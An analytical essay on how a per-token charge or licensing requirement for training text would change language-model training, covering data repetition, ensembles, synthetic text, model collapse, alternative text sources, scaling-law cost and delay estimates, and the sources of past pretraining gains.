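The number of times a developer can usefully repeat its training data may depend on how much unique text it has per model parameter. This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved for a simple statistical model that a bigger dataset can go through more epochs before repetition stops helping, and they saw the same pattern in language models trained on up to 200 billion repeated tokens. But when Chai and Xiong kept the dataset at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about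 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. A frontier developer that lost most of its text and kept building larger models would have less and less text per parameter, so it could not rely on the same number of epochs each time.

A developer short of text can also add computer code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python to the training data could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests that involved only ordinary language.

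### When repetition makes a model worse

In the formula above, an extra epoch always helps at least slightly. In practice, too many epochs make a model worse at predicting new text, because it has fitted itself to the details of its training data. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for it to the scaling law:

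L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are the ones Hoffmann and colleagues used, with every repeated token counted as if it were new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which is zero when the model sees the text once. It grows with more epochs and a larger model, and shrinks with more unique text. P sets the size of the penalty, and δ, γ and κ set how quickly it changes with each of those quantities. In the experiments δ was greater than 1, so each extra epoch raised the penalty by more than the one before.

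The law implies that a developer with a fixed dataset should eventually stop adding epochs and build a larger model instead. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best choice was a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten epochs according to the original scaling law, and one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs according to theirs. They trained both and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Their model had the better perplexity, at 17.7 compared with 20.4.

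Developers can also reduce the penalty itself by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual level cut P by about 70%. The higher setting made models worse when they saw the text only once, so it is useful mainly when text is scarce. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one.

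Repeating data can look worse than it is when weight decay is held fixed. Baron and colleagues showed that with the recipe from Lovelace and colleagues, the best achievable loss on a small dataset falls as compute grows, then rises. They traced part of the problem to using the same weight decay at every scale, and their own experiments showed that it should increase with both model size and the number of epochs.

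### Combining several models

Even with the right settings, a single model stops improving after enough passes over the same text. A developer can then use its compute for an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on that text. Each model starts from different random parameters and learns somewhat different patterns, so averaging their predictions cancels some of their errors.

Kim and colleagues estimated that ensembles trained on 200 million tokens could match a standard recipe given 5.17 times as much text. That figure is a projection for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe given 3.75 times as much text.

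Running several models for every answer would be expensive, but researchers avoided most of that cost by training a single model with 300 million parameters on the original text mixed with text from an ensemble of eight models of that size. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They also tried ensembles on a more practical task, improving an existing model at mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of the gain came from better training settings, which the model with more text did not get, but the result is still promising for a developer that can obtain only a small specialist dataset.

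Mandal, Berman and colleagues took repetition much further in *q0* (June 2026). They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy every two passes through the data. After saving each copy, they raised the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, so that the next copy would settle on a different solution. They also trained each new copy to match the previous one's predictions. Finally, they chose how much weight to give each copy in the average.

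Eight ordinary models trained for 256 epochs in total performed as well as a basic recipe given about 10 times as much text. The new method raised this to 12 times with the same 256 epochs. Training for 960 epochs, almost four times as many, raised it only to about 12.9 times.

Baron and colleagues published rules in October 2026 for dividing compute among larger models, more epochs and more ensemble members. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations. Their rules gave a loss of 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much, a perplexity 14% lower than the earlier recipe's best. Their results kept improving as they added models, up to the largest budget they tested.

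Their rule of thumb is that an ensemble is worth training once compute exceeds about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of unique tokens. The threshold is only 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens, but about 7 × 10²⁹ for the 33 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is more than a thousand times the compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. A developer with as much compute as that run would benefit from an ensemble only if it had fewer than about 740 billion unique tokens, or roughly 2% of DeepSeek's dataset. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens and may not hold at this scale. If it does, an ensemble would help a developer that had suffered a drastic loss of text, but not one that had lost half.

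### Having models write the text

Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten. In rephrasing, a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same information in another form, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a set of questions and answers. A developer can also ask a model to write from scratch, for example a textbook chapter based on a few keywords, but the content then depends on what the model already knows.

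*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rephrased text and textbook-style text with ordinary web text in more than 1,000 training runs. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text on its own was clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter could also do.

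Larger models may gain less from synthetic text, which became less attractive when Kang and colleagues extended their fitted curves to bigger models. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, also found that mixing synthetic text with other text worked better than using either alone, but the best proportion changed with model size and compute.

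For a developer short of human text, how far synthetic text can stretch the supply matters more than how much it speeds up training. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) measured this by testing models on ordinary web text. Rephrasing each document many times was as good as having 1.48 times as much web text. Joining 32 rewritten versions of a document into one long document raised this to 1.64 times, and the best method, lengthening documents with passages of added reasoning, reached 1.80 times. These gains are useful but much smaller than the claim of five to ten times faster training might suggest.

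The most ambitious experiment used hardly any human text directly. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that the company PleIAs made from about 80 million tokens of seed text. The seed text consisted of 58,698 Wikipedia articles, some cookery pages and other documents. One model wrote questions about each passage, varying their difficulty, style and language. Another wrote answers and the reasoning behind them, using the passage and a related one as sources. About a fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, so that models trained on the dataset would not learn to answer everything confidently.

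PleIAs trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two others with the same compute each, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model did poorly on tests of broad knowledge not covered by the few tens of thousands of articles it learned from.

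SYNTH also relied indirectly on more human text than the 80 million tokens. Its question-writing model was built from Google's Gemma 3, and its answer-writing model was trained on examples from a frontier model. Gemma 3 and the frontier model had both already been trained on a large amount of human writing. Similarly, the megadocs experiment used Llama 3.1 as its rewriting model, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A developer with an old model can therefore use it to keep drawing on text acquired before a charge took effect. A newcomer would have to rely on someone else's model, perhaps by training on a rival's outputs.

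Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested combinations of instructions, rewriting models and source texts, and used the best one to produce 486 billion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The team generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, mostly by rephrasing.

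Producing that much text is affordable. Kang and colleagues found that rewriting models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model of that size would need about 1.3 × 10²³ operations to write 8 trillion tokens, a tenth of the number used to pretrain Trinity Large. If a rented chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about 9 cents. Processing the source pages might double that cost. The data broker's rate for human text was $750 for the same number of tokens.

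### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each one trains on text written by the one before, a process they called model collapse. Rare words and facts disappear first, and the output becomes narrower with every generation. Many people concluded that synthetic text would damage future models, especially as AI-written pages spread across the web.

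Sampling explains much of the effect. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a million. A model that writes a million pages with the same frequencies has a 37% chance of leaving the fact out. If it does, a model trained only on those pages cannot learn the fact, and each later generation loses more facts.

The danger is much smaller if developers keep the human text. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it write new text, and trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The second model did better than the first. Mandal and colleagues got a similar result when they trained each copy both on the human text and to match its predecessor's probabilities. They suggest that a model can learn more from the full list of probabilities than from the text alone. If a sentence ends with "dog", for example, the probabilities also show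 that "puppy" would have been a better guess than "Tuesday".

Rephrasing gives further protection against collapse because each new document starts from a human one. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in a single round of training on rephrased text, but mixtures containing textbook-style text did show the pattern that theories of collapse predict. *It's All Training* found a related lack of variety in questions that a single large model wrote from a rotating set of instructions. PleIAs avoided the problem by choosing the type, difficulty and style of each question at random before the model wrote it.

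Model collapse is therefore a good reason to think that developers will keep needing human text, but it isn't a basis for estimating how much. The best mixtures in Kang and colleagues' experiments were about 30% rephrased text. If human text became expensive, a developer could raise that share, probably with some loss of quality, or keep the share the same and repeat the human text.

### Human writing from outside the open web

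Developers can also use human-written text that is not on public web pages. According to *It's All Training*, most AI developers have broadened their training data beyond web crawls, in some cases by adding digitised cultural heritage and scientific literature.

Printed books are the most obvious source. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books in the world. At 100,000 tokens each, they would hold 13 trillion tokens, two fifths the size of DeepSeek's dataset. Buying and scanning them for $10 each would cost $1.3 billion. However, many are rare, and some of their text is already online. A developer that buys its copies may avoid licence fees in the United States, but a tax per token would still apply to the scanned text.

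Private text is even more plentiful, but most of it is in messages and social media posts that no single developer can collect. Brokers can buy smaller collections, such as a company's old emails and documents.

Conversations with chatbots are easier to obtain because developers already have them. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train new models on the chats of users who did not opt out. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day. If the average message is 50 tokens long, users write about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Much of this text must be repetitive, private or pasted from elsewhere, so the useful amount could be far smaller. The supply grows with the number of users, and a charge on web text would not apply to these chats. The charge would also favour companies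 that already have popular chatbots.

Work commissioned from experts is at the other extreme. A specialist who earns $100 an hour and writes 500 words an hour costs $150,000 per million tokens, so $1 billion would buy fewer than 7 billion tokens, about 0.02% of DeepSeek's dataset. Experts therefore cannot supply the bulk of pretraining text at any plausible budget, and developers use them mainly for material where a small amount makes a difference, such as worked examples, grading and reinforcement learning tasks.

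### From millions of tokens to trillions

The experiments with the largest gains from repetition used the least text.

| Study | Unique tokens in the largest repeated dataset | Largest model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 44 billion in the four-epoch comparison | 8.7 billion parameters | Four epochs cost 0.5% in loss |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion parameters | Equivalent to 3.75 times as much text, measured at 200 million tokens |
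| Baron and colleagues | 400 million | 398 million parameters | Perplexity 14% lower than the earlier recipe, at 100 million tokens |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 1.8 billion parameters | Equivalent to 12.9 times as much text |

The multiples are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues measured theirs against a more carefully tuned recipe than Mandal and colleagues did. More importantly, all of these datasets are far smaller than those used to train frontier models. DeepSeek's training dataset is 750 times larger than the 44 billion tokens in Muennighoff and colleagues' test and 330,000 times larger than a dataset of 100 million tokens. Yan and colleagues cite an even larger dataset, of 36 trillion tokens, for the Chinese model Qwen3.

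Two results suggest that the gains would persist at that scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply that the advantage would stay roughly constant with more text. Yan and colleagues' theory implies that larger datasets can be repeated more times. However, Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their constants hold for frontier models. Chai and Xiong trained models of at most 2 billion parameters without weight decay, and they tested only how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks.

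The uncertainty is greatest for severe shortages. If a charge led developers to give up half or three quarters of their text, they could train on the rest for two to four epochs. Researchers have tested this on models with billions of parameters and datasets of tens of billions of tokens. A licensing rule that removed 99% of DeepSeek's text would leave 330 billion tokens. Matching the original amount of training would take 100 epochs, far past the point where ordinary repetition stops helping, so the developer would have to depend on heavy weight decay, ensembles and synthetic text. Researchers have tested those methods together only on small models, and a frontier developer would have to risk a very expensive training run to find out whether they work on large ones.

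## How a price on data would change a training run

A developer that has to pay for text can buy less of it and spend more on computing. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) models this choice with two prices, one for each unique piece of training data and one for each arithmetic operation. The developer can minimize either the cost of reaching a target loss or the loss it reaches on a fixed budget, and both approaches lead to the same set of best plans. A charge on data slows the developer only if every plan that avoids the charge is also expensive.

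### Replacing text with a larger model

A developer that trains on less text increases the data penalty in the scaling law, but can get back to the same loss by adding parameters, which reduces the size penalty. The larger model needs more computing for each token but processes fewer tokens, so the first cuts in text add very little to the total computing. Later cuts add far more, because each further drop in the size penalty requires a bigger increase in size, and the size penalty cannot fall below zero.

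Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The lowest loss this much compute can buy is about 1.80, from a model with 330 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. The size penalty is then 0.049 and the data penalty 0.060. If the developer keeps only a fraction f of the text, the compute it needs for the same loss grows by this factor:

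m = f × [1 − (α/β)(f^(−β) − 1)]^(−1/α)

The bracket is the share of the original size penalty that the developer can still accept. Raising it to the power −1/α gives the growth in parameters, and multiplying by f accounts for the smaller number of tokens. The formula does not include the size of the run, so the same factors apply to any run that starts from the best balance of parameters and text.

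With half the text, the data penalty rises to 0.073, so the size penalty has to fall to 0.036. That takes a model of 800 billion parameters and 1.2 times the original compute. With a quarter of the text, the developer needs 4.1 trillion parameters and 3.1 times the compute. With an eighth, it needs a model 12,000 times larger than the original and about 1,500 times the compute, which is infeasible in practice. Below about 12% of the text, no model of any size would reach the target.

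The original constants contained errors, so the calculation is worth repeating with other fits. One is the correction by Besiroglu and colleagues. Another is from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), which fitted the same formula to new experiments and got A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435.

| Fit | Best model for 10²⁶ operations | Best amount of text | Compute with half the text | With a quarter | With an eighth |
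|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 330 billion parameters | 50 trillion tokens | 1.2 times | 3.1 times | 1,500 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.0 trillion parameters | 16 trillion tokens | 1.3 times | 4.3 times | Impossible |
| Qin and colleagues | 2.3 trillion parameters | 7 trillion tokens | 1.3 times | 3.8 times | 8,400 times |

The fits differ by a factor of seven in how much text the developer should use in the first place. Qin and colleagues' largest model had only 600 million parameters, so their row is a very long extrapolation. But all three fits give nearly the same results for substitution: losing half the text is cheap to make up for, losing three quarters is expensive, and losing seven eighths is nearly impossible to make up for without another source of data.

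The substitution figures would also hold under some changes to the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a scaling law that raises the sum of the two penalties to a power before adding the unavoidable loss. This changes how fast the loss falls, but combinations of parameters and text that gave the same loss as each other still do, provided the exponents inside the sum stay the same.

A larger model also costs more to run after training. A model with 2.4 times the parameters needs about 2.4 times as much computation per token. Developers that expect heavy use would therefore cut their training text by less than these figures.

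### The price at which cutting text pays

Pricing the exchange requires a price for compute. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and costs $2 an hour. The run of 10²⁶ operations then costs about $139 million, or $2.75 per million tokens processed. A charge of a few cents per million tokens would add little to that cost, but a charge of $100 would far exceed it.

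Under the original constants, halving the training text adds $30 million to the computing bill and saves 25 trillion tokens, so it lowers the total cost only if text costs more than about $1.20 per million tokens. Halving the text again adds $264 million and saves 12.6 trillion tokens, for a break-even price of $21 per million. A third halving would add more than $200 billion and save 6.3 trillion tokens, for a break-even price of $34,000 per million. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues raise the first two break-even prices to about $4 and $100, and those from Qin and colleagues raise them to about $10 and $200.

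A developer does not have to cut in halves, and a general rule gives the cheapest plan at any price. Adding 1% to the parameters raises the computing bill by 1% and lowers the loss in proportion to α times the size penalty. Adding 1% to the text raises both the computing bill and the data bill by 1%, and lowers the loss in proportion to β times the data penalty. In the cheapest plan, the last dollar spent on each buys the same improvement, so:

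data bill / computing bill = (β × data penalty) / (α × size penalty) − 1

When text is free, the right-hand side is zero and the rule gives the usual best balance between model size and amount of text. As the price rises, the developer uses a larger model and less text. The table shows the cheapest way to reach the same loss of 1.80 if the developer pays for every token it processes.

| Charge per million tokens | Training tokens | Parameters | Computing bill | Charge paid | Total |
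|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 trillion | 330 billion | $139 million | $0 | $139 million |
| $10 | 20 trillion | 1.2 trillion | $202 million | $202 million | $404 million |
| $100 | 12 trillion | 4.6 trillion | $466 million | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $750 | 9 trillion | 17 trillion | $1.3 billion | $6.9 billion | $8.2 billion |

The highest charge is the data broker's rate for human text, one of the lower estimates of what training data would cost. At that price, the developer would cut its text by more than four fifths and still pay 59 times the original bill. If it kept to its original plan, it would owe $38 billion. Raising the charge from $100 to $750 would reduce the text by only another quarter, because by then the developer has little room left to substitute.

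### Charging for text once or for every pass

These figures apply to a developer that cannot train on the same text twice. If the developer can reuse text, the effect of a charge depends on whether the state counts unique tokens or all tokens processed.

Suppose the charge applies once to each unique token, however often the developer trains on it. The developer can then buy less text and train on it more times. The table combines the original scaling law with Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for the value of repeated text, and keeps the model at 330 billion parameters when the developer repeats text.

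| Unique text kept | Passes needed for the same loss | Compute with repetition | Compute without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.0 | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| A quarter | 4.3 | 1.1 times | 3.1 times |
| An eighth | 10 | 1.3 times | 1,500 times |

Cutting the text by three quarters would add about $12 million in computing costs, or 31 cents for every million tokens cut. Nearly any charge worth collecting would exceed that.

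If the charge is $10 per million unique tokens and the developer can make at most four passes over the data, its cheapest plan is to buy 7.8 trillion tokens and train a model of about 650 billion parameters. Its total bill is $245 million, compared with $404 million if it has to pay the same rate on every pass.

Bryant and Liu get a more extreme version of the same result using a formula that penalizes overfitting. In their example, a developer has a fixed budget that would buy about 10²² operations. If data is free, it trains a 5.2-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens, using each token once. At a price they associate with licensed text, it buys only 6.3 billion tokens and trains on them about 80 times. Data takes up 63% of the budget, and the loss rises from 2.14 to 2.30. The model shrinks to 1.2 billion parameters because the budget is fixed and a large model would overfit such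 a small dataset. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Qin and colleagues give a reason to doubt that frontier developers could repeat text so cheaply. They trained models of up to 600 million parameters and measured how much each repeated token was worth compared with a new one. The value fell as the models grew and as they had more text for each parameter. In their formula, D + ηD′ replaces the number of training tokens, where D is the original text, D′ is the repeated text and η is the value of a repeated token, from 0 to 1. However many passes the developer makes, the repeated text can add at most a certain multiple of D:

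R\* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, they estimate ln K at 10.93, ρ at −0.42 and σ at −0.41. With 330 billion parameters and 12.6 trillion unique tokens, R\* is about 0.23, so unlimited repetition would help only as much as adding 23% more text. A developer that lost three quarters of its data would then have to rely mainly on a larger model, and would need much closer to 3.1 times the original compute than 1.1 times.

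But this calculation applies Qin and colleagues' formula to a model 550 times larger than any they trained. The formula may be too pessimistic about larger models, since it implies that loss would rise by roughly 2% in Muennighoff and colleagues' four-pass test, about four times the measured increase. The formula also conflicts with Yan and colleagues' finding that larger datasets tolerate more repetition.

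Their results for rewritten text are similar. They extrapolate again and conclude that paraphrasing stops helping for models with 7 billion parameters or more. The team behind Trinity Large evidently expected otherwise, since it trained that much bigger model on a large amount of rephrased text.

A charge on every token processed would make repetition as expensive as new text. It would work much like a tax on compute, because each extra pass over the data would add to both the computing bill and the charge. Unlike a compute tax, however, it would encourage developers to train larger models on fewer tokens, because the charge per token is the same whatever the model's size. A compute tax raises the whole computing bill by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the best balance of parameters and text.

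### When there is no more text to buy

The calculations so far assume that a developer has as much free text as it wants. If web text is running out, the developer already has less than it wants, and a tax may not change how much it uses.

Suppose the best plan would use 50 trillion tokens, but the developer can find only 12.6 trillion and repeating them does not help. It trains a model of 4.1 trillion parameters at a cost of $433 million. Another million tokens would let it use a slightly smaller model and save about $85 in computing. If the state charges $10 per million tokens, giving up text would cost the developer more than it saved in tax. The developer therefore trains the same model on the same text and pays $126 million in tax. Any rate up to about $85 would likewise raise money without reducing the amount of text used.

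Economists make a similar argument about land. A tax on land value does not reduce the amount of land, and someone who already wants more land than they can get will not leave any of it idle to avoid a modest tax. Baron and colleagues find that when text is free but limited, the best policy is likewise to use all of it, at the compute budgets that matter in practice.

Repeating data lowers the tax rate at which a developer starts to use less text. If Muennighoff and colleagues' formula holds at this scale, the developer can replace the last million tokens with extra passes over the rest of its data for less than $2. A charge of $10 per million unique tokens would then lead it to use less text, but the replacement would cost it little. If repetition works badly, the text is too valuable to give up, and the developer pays the tax. Neither case slows the developer much unless the payments leave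 it short of money.

The argument fails under several conditions:

- The rate is high. Above $85 per million tokens in this example, the developer would start to give up text even without repetition. Most estimates of what licences would cost are well above that.
- The developer has a fixed budget. If it has only the $433 million it was going to spend on computing, a tax bill of $126 million cuts its compute by 29%. The model gets worse even though the developer uses exactly as much text as before.
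- The state taxes new data of every kind. The stock of old web pages is fixed, but developers can add to their supply by scanning books, collecting chats and generating text. A tax on all of these makes the supply grow more slowly.

A flat tax on all data would fall hardest on synthetic text, the cheapest replacement for web text. Synthetic text might cost 9 cents per million tokens to generate, so a tax of $10 per million tokens would make it more than 100 times as expensive. The same tax would add 10% to the cost of scanned books at $100 per million, and less than 0.01% to the cost of expert writing at $150,000 per million.

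A price paid only when a developer acquires text would have less effect than a tax on each training run. Bryant and Liu point out that money already spent on data does not affect the best plan from then on. Leaving some of the data unused brings no refund and makes the model worse. Developers that scraped the web before the charge took effect would keep using their copies, and only newcomers would pay for that text.

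### From higher cost to delay

A developer that cannot afford a more expensive training run can wait until better methods make it cheaper. If the charge multiplies the cost of reaching a certain ability by m, and better methods make that ability g times cheaper every year, the delay in years is:

delay = ln(m) / ln(g)

Doubling costs causes a delay of ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months, if efficiency improves threefold each year. The delay is 3.6 months if efficiency improves tenfold each year. The table applies the formula to the earlier examples.

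| Case | Cost multiple | Delay if efficiency triples each year | Delay if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the text, with repetition | 1.1 | 1 month | Under 1 month |
| Half the text, without repetition | 1.2 | 2 months | 1 month |
| $10 per million unique tokens, with four passes | 1.8 | 6 months | 3 months |
| $10 per million tokens on every pass | 2.9 | 12 months | 6 months |
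| A quarter of the text, without repetition | 3.1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| $750 per million tokens on every pass | 59 | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |

In this formula, delay grows with the logarithm of cost, so quadrupling a developer's costs delays it only twice as long as doubling them. A charge therefore has to be very high, and hard to avoid, to delay a developer by several years.

The formula rests on several assumptions, some of which make the delay look too long and others too short:

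- The developer's budget stays the same. If the developer can raise more money or accept lower profits, it can pay at once and there is no delay. If its budget doubles every year while efficiency triples, a doubled cost delays it by 4.6 months instead of 7.6.
- The charge applies to everything the developer spends on the model. If pretraining is only a quarter of the total and the charge doubles that part, the total rises by 25%. The delay falls to 2.4 months with threefold efficiency gains and 1.2 months with tenfold gains.
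- Better methods reduce the data bill as quickly as the computing bill. In the example with $10 per unique token, the developer pays $78 million for text. With a budget of $139 million, it has $61 million left for computing that costs $167 million. If better methods save only computing, it has to wait 11 months instead of 6.
- The developer can get all the text it is willing to pay for. If owners refuse to sell, the scaling law may allow no way to reach the target, and a higher budget would not help.
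- The charge does not change how fast methods improve.

Even if all of these hold, the charge causes a single delay and does not slow progress afterwards. A developer that falls 7.6 months behind schedule stays 7.6 months behind. To keep adding to the delay, the state would have to keep raising the charge faster than developers find ways to reduce it.

### Rewarding methods that need less text

A charge on training text would probably change the speed of research. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive, firms look for inventions that use less of it, an effect economists call induced innovation. A charge on text would reward researchers for finding ways to make models learn more from each page.

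In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel call for research on "price-optimal" language models, which would split a fixed budget between data and computing in the best way. They also want training methods that need less data, and mention the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train the best language model on a small dataset. They aim to make paying writers affordable, but the same research could be a drawback for someone who wants AI to advance more slowly.

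Some data-saving methods would speed up development even where text is free. Suppose a new method lets a model learn as much from one token as it now learns from two, with no extra computing per token. A developer could reach the same result by processing half as many tokens, so under the scaling law the method would help as much as doubling the developer's compute. Rivals in countries without the charge could use the method too, and everyone would still have it if the state later abolished the charge. Methods such as extra passes and ensembles carry less of this risk because they save text by using more compute, so a developer with plenty of free text would have little reason to adopt them.

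A small increase in the pace of research could eventually cancel the delay. Suppose a charge doubles a developer's costs but also raises the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 3.5 times. The developer would catch up with its original schedule after ln 2 / ln(3.5/3), or about four and a half years, and then move ahead of it. The 3.5 is only an illustration, and a modest charge might not speed up research at all, because developers already expect to run short of good text and so already have a strong reason to look for more efficient methods.

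### Which text a developer loses

A developer that had to cut its dataset because of a flat charge per token would start with spam, near-copies and badly written pages, which teach a model the least. Losing half the tokens in this way would harm the model less than the scaling law predicts. Licences could have the opposite effect if the owners of the best text asked for the highest prices.

Some legal scholars who study training data also distinguish between text that people would publish anyway and text that may disappear if nobody pays for it. Universities, governments and open-source projects have their own reasons to keep material public. A large newspaper that blocks AI crawlers is usually bargaining for a better deal and will keep publishing either way. A small specialist site is more fragile, because if people get its information from a chatbot and stop visiting, its advertising income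 may no longer cover its costs, and it may close or put up a paywall.

Gearspace, a long-running forum for audio engineers, is one site near that margin. A forum with 100 million tokens would make up 0.0002% of a 50-trillion-token dataset, so removing it would not visibly change a model's overall loss. But if few other sites covered the same ground, models would get worse at answering questions about recording equipment. Losing many such sites would leave gaps in specialist knowledge, and old copies would become less useful as the subjects changed. This would harm people who rely on models for those subjects but do little to slow general progress.

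On this view, the law should provide a standard licence only if the text is valuable for training, its owner would probably withdraw it without payment, and the two sides cannot reach a deal because negotiating would cost too much. The owner could accept the licence, at a price high enough to keep the site open, or refuse it and negotiate alone. Offering everyone the same payment might backfire, since open sites could close themselves off to qualify. A narrow licence would give developers more text, so a campaigner who wanted data to become scarce would have reason to oppose it.

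## How much web text has contributed to better pretraining

A charge on data can slow AI only if training on more text is an important cause of progress. People who discuss this premise often run together three separate claims about web text:

- Developers need at least some of it to build a good language model.
- Models improve because developers train on more of it.
- Models improve because developers pick better pages from it.

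A tax per token mainly affects how much text a developer uses. It also gives developers a reason to pick better pages, which produce the same result with fewer taxed tokens. Licensing can limit the choice of pages as well as the amount of text, because owners can refuse to sell.

### What more text has done

The scaling law gives a rough measure of how much developers have gained from using more text. Under the refitted constants, GPT-3's limited size adds 0.059 to its loss, and its limited training text, 300 billion tokens, adds 0.132. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would have a loss of about 1.95, while a model the size of GPT-3 trained on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would have a loss of 1.90. Larger models alone therefore could not have reduced loss as much as more text could.

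Developers could have gained some of the benefit of more web text by repeating the text they already had. According to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, sixteen passes over GPT-3's training text would have closed about 70% of the gap between GPT-3 and the same model trained on 33 trillion tokens. This estimate is probably too high for a model with so little unique text per parameter.

Test scores also suggest that scale is important. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and finds that scaling alone accounts for more than all of the rise in scores. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so this result can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of larger models. The paper also finds that, away from the frontier, better methods have let developers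 build much smaller models that perform nearly as well.

### Old and new data, old and new models

Separating the effect of better text from that of better model design takes an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and J. Han published one in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe for building a model, including its design and training settings. For 2019, they paired GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. For 2025, they paired the recipe for OLMo 2, an open model, with UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection of web pages.

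Patel and Han trained models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations and several model sizes at each budget. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it.

The results are compute-equivalent gains. If a new method needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach a score that the old one reached with 10¹⁹, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7.

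Across all 49 combinations of dataset and recipe, adding a fixed bonus for each dataset to a fixed bonus for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. A good dataset therefore helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. Changing both together gave a compute gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 for data by 3.7 for recipes. Some of the benefit overlaps, so the figure of 12 overstates what better data added to a recipe that was improving anyway.

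### Why the gain came from selection

Almost none of the gain from data can have come from larger datasets. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations uses fewer than 6 billion tokens to train a model of about 290 million parameters. Even the smallest dataset, OpenWebText, has more tokens than that.

Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, but researchers changed how they chose the pages. For the recent datasets, they trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model and kept only those.

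A bigger and more varied dataset can do worse on these tests. Models trained on the Pile, an older dataset whose 22 sources include scientific papers, code, patents and parliamentary debates, scored below those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think most of that material doesn't help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger training runs, which would need more text than OpenWebText contains.

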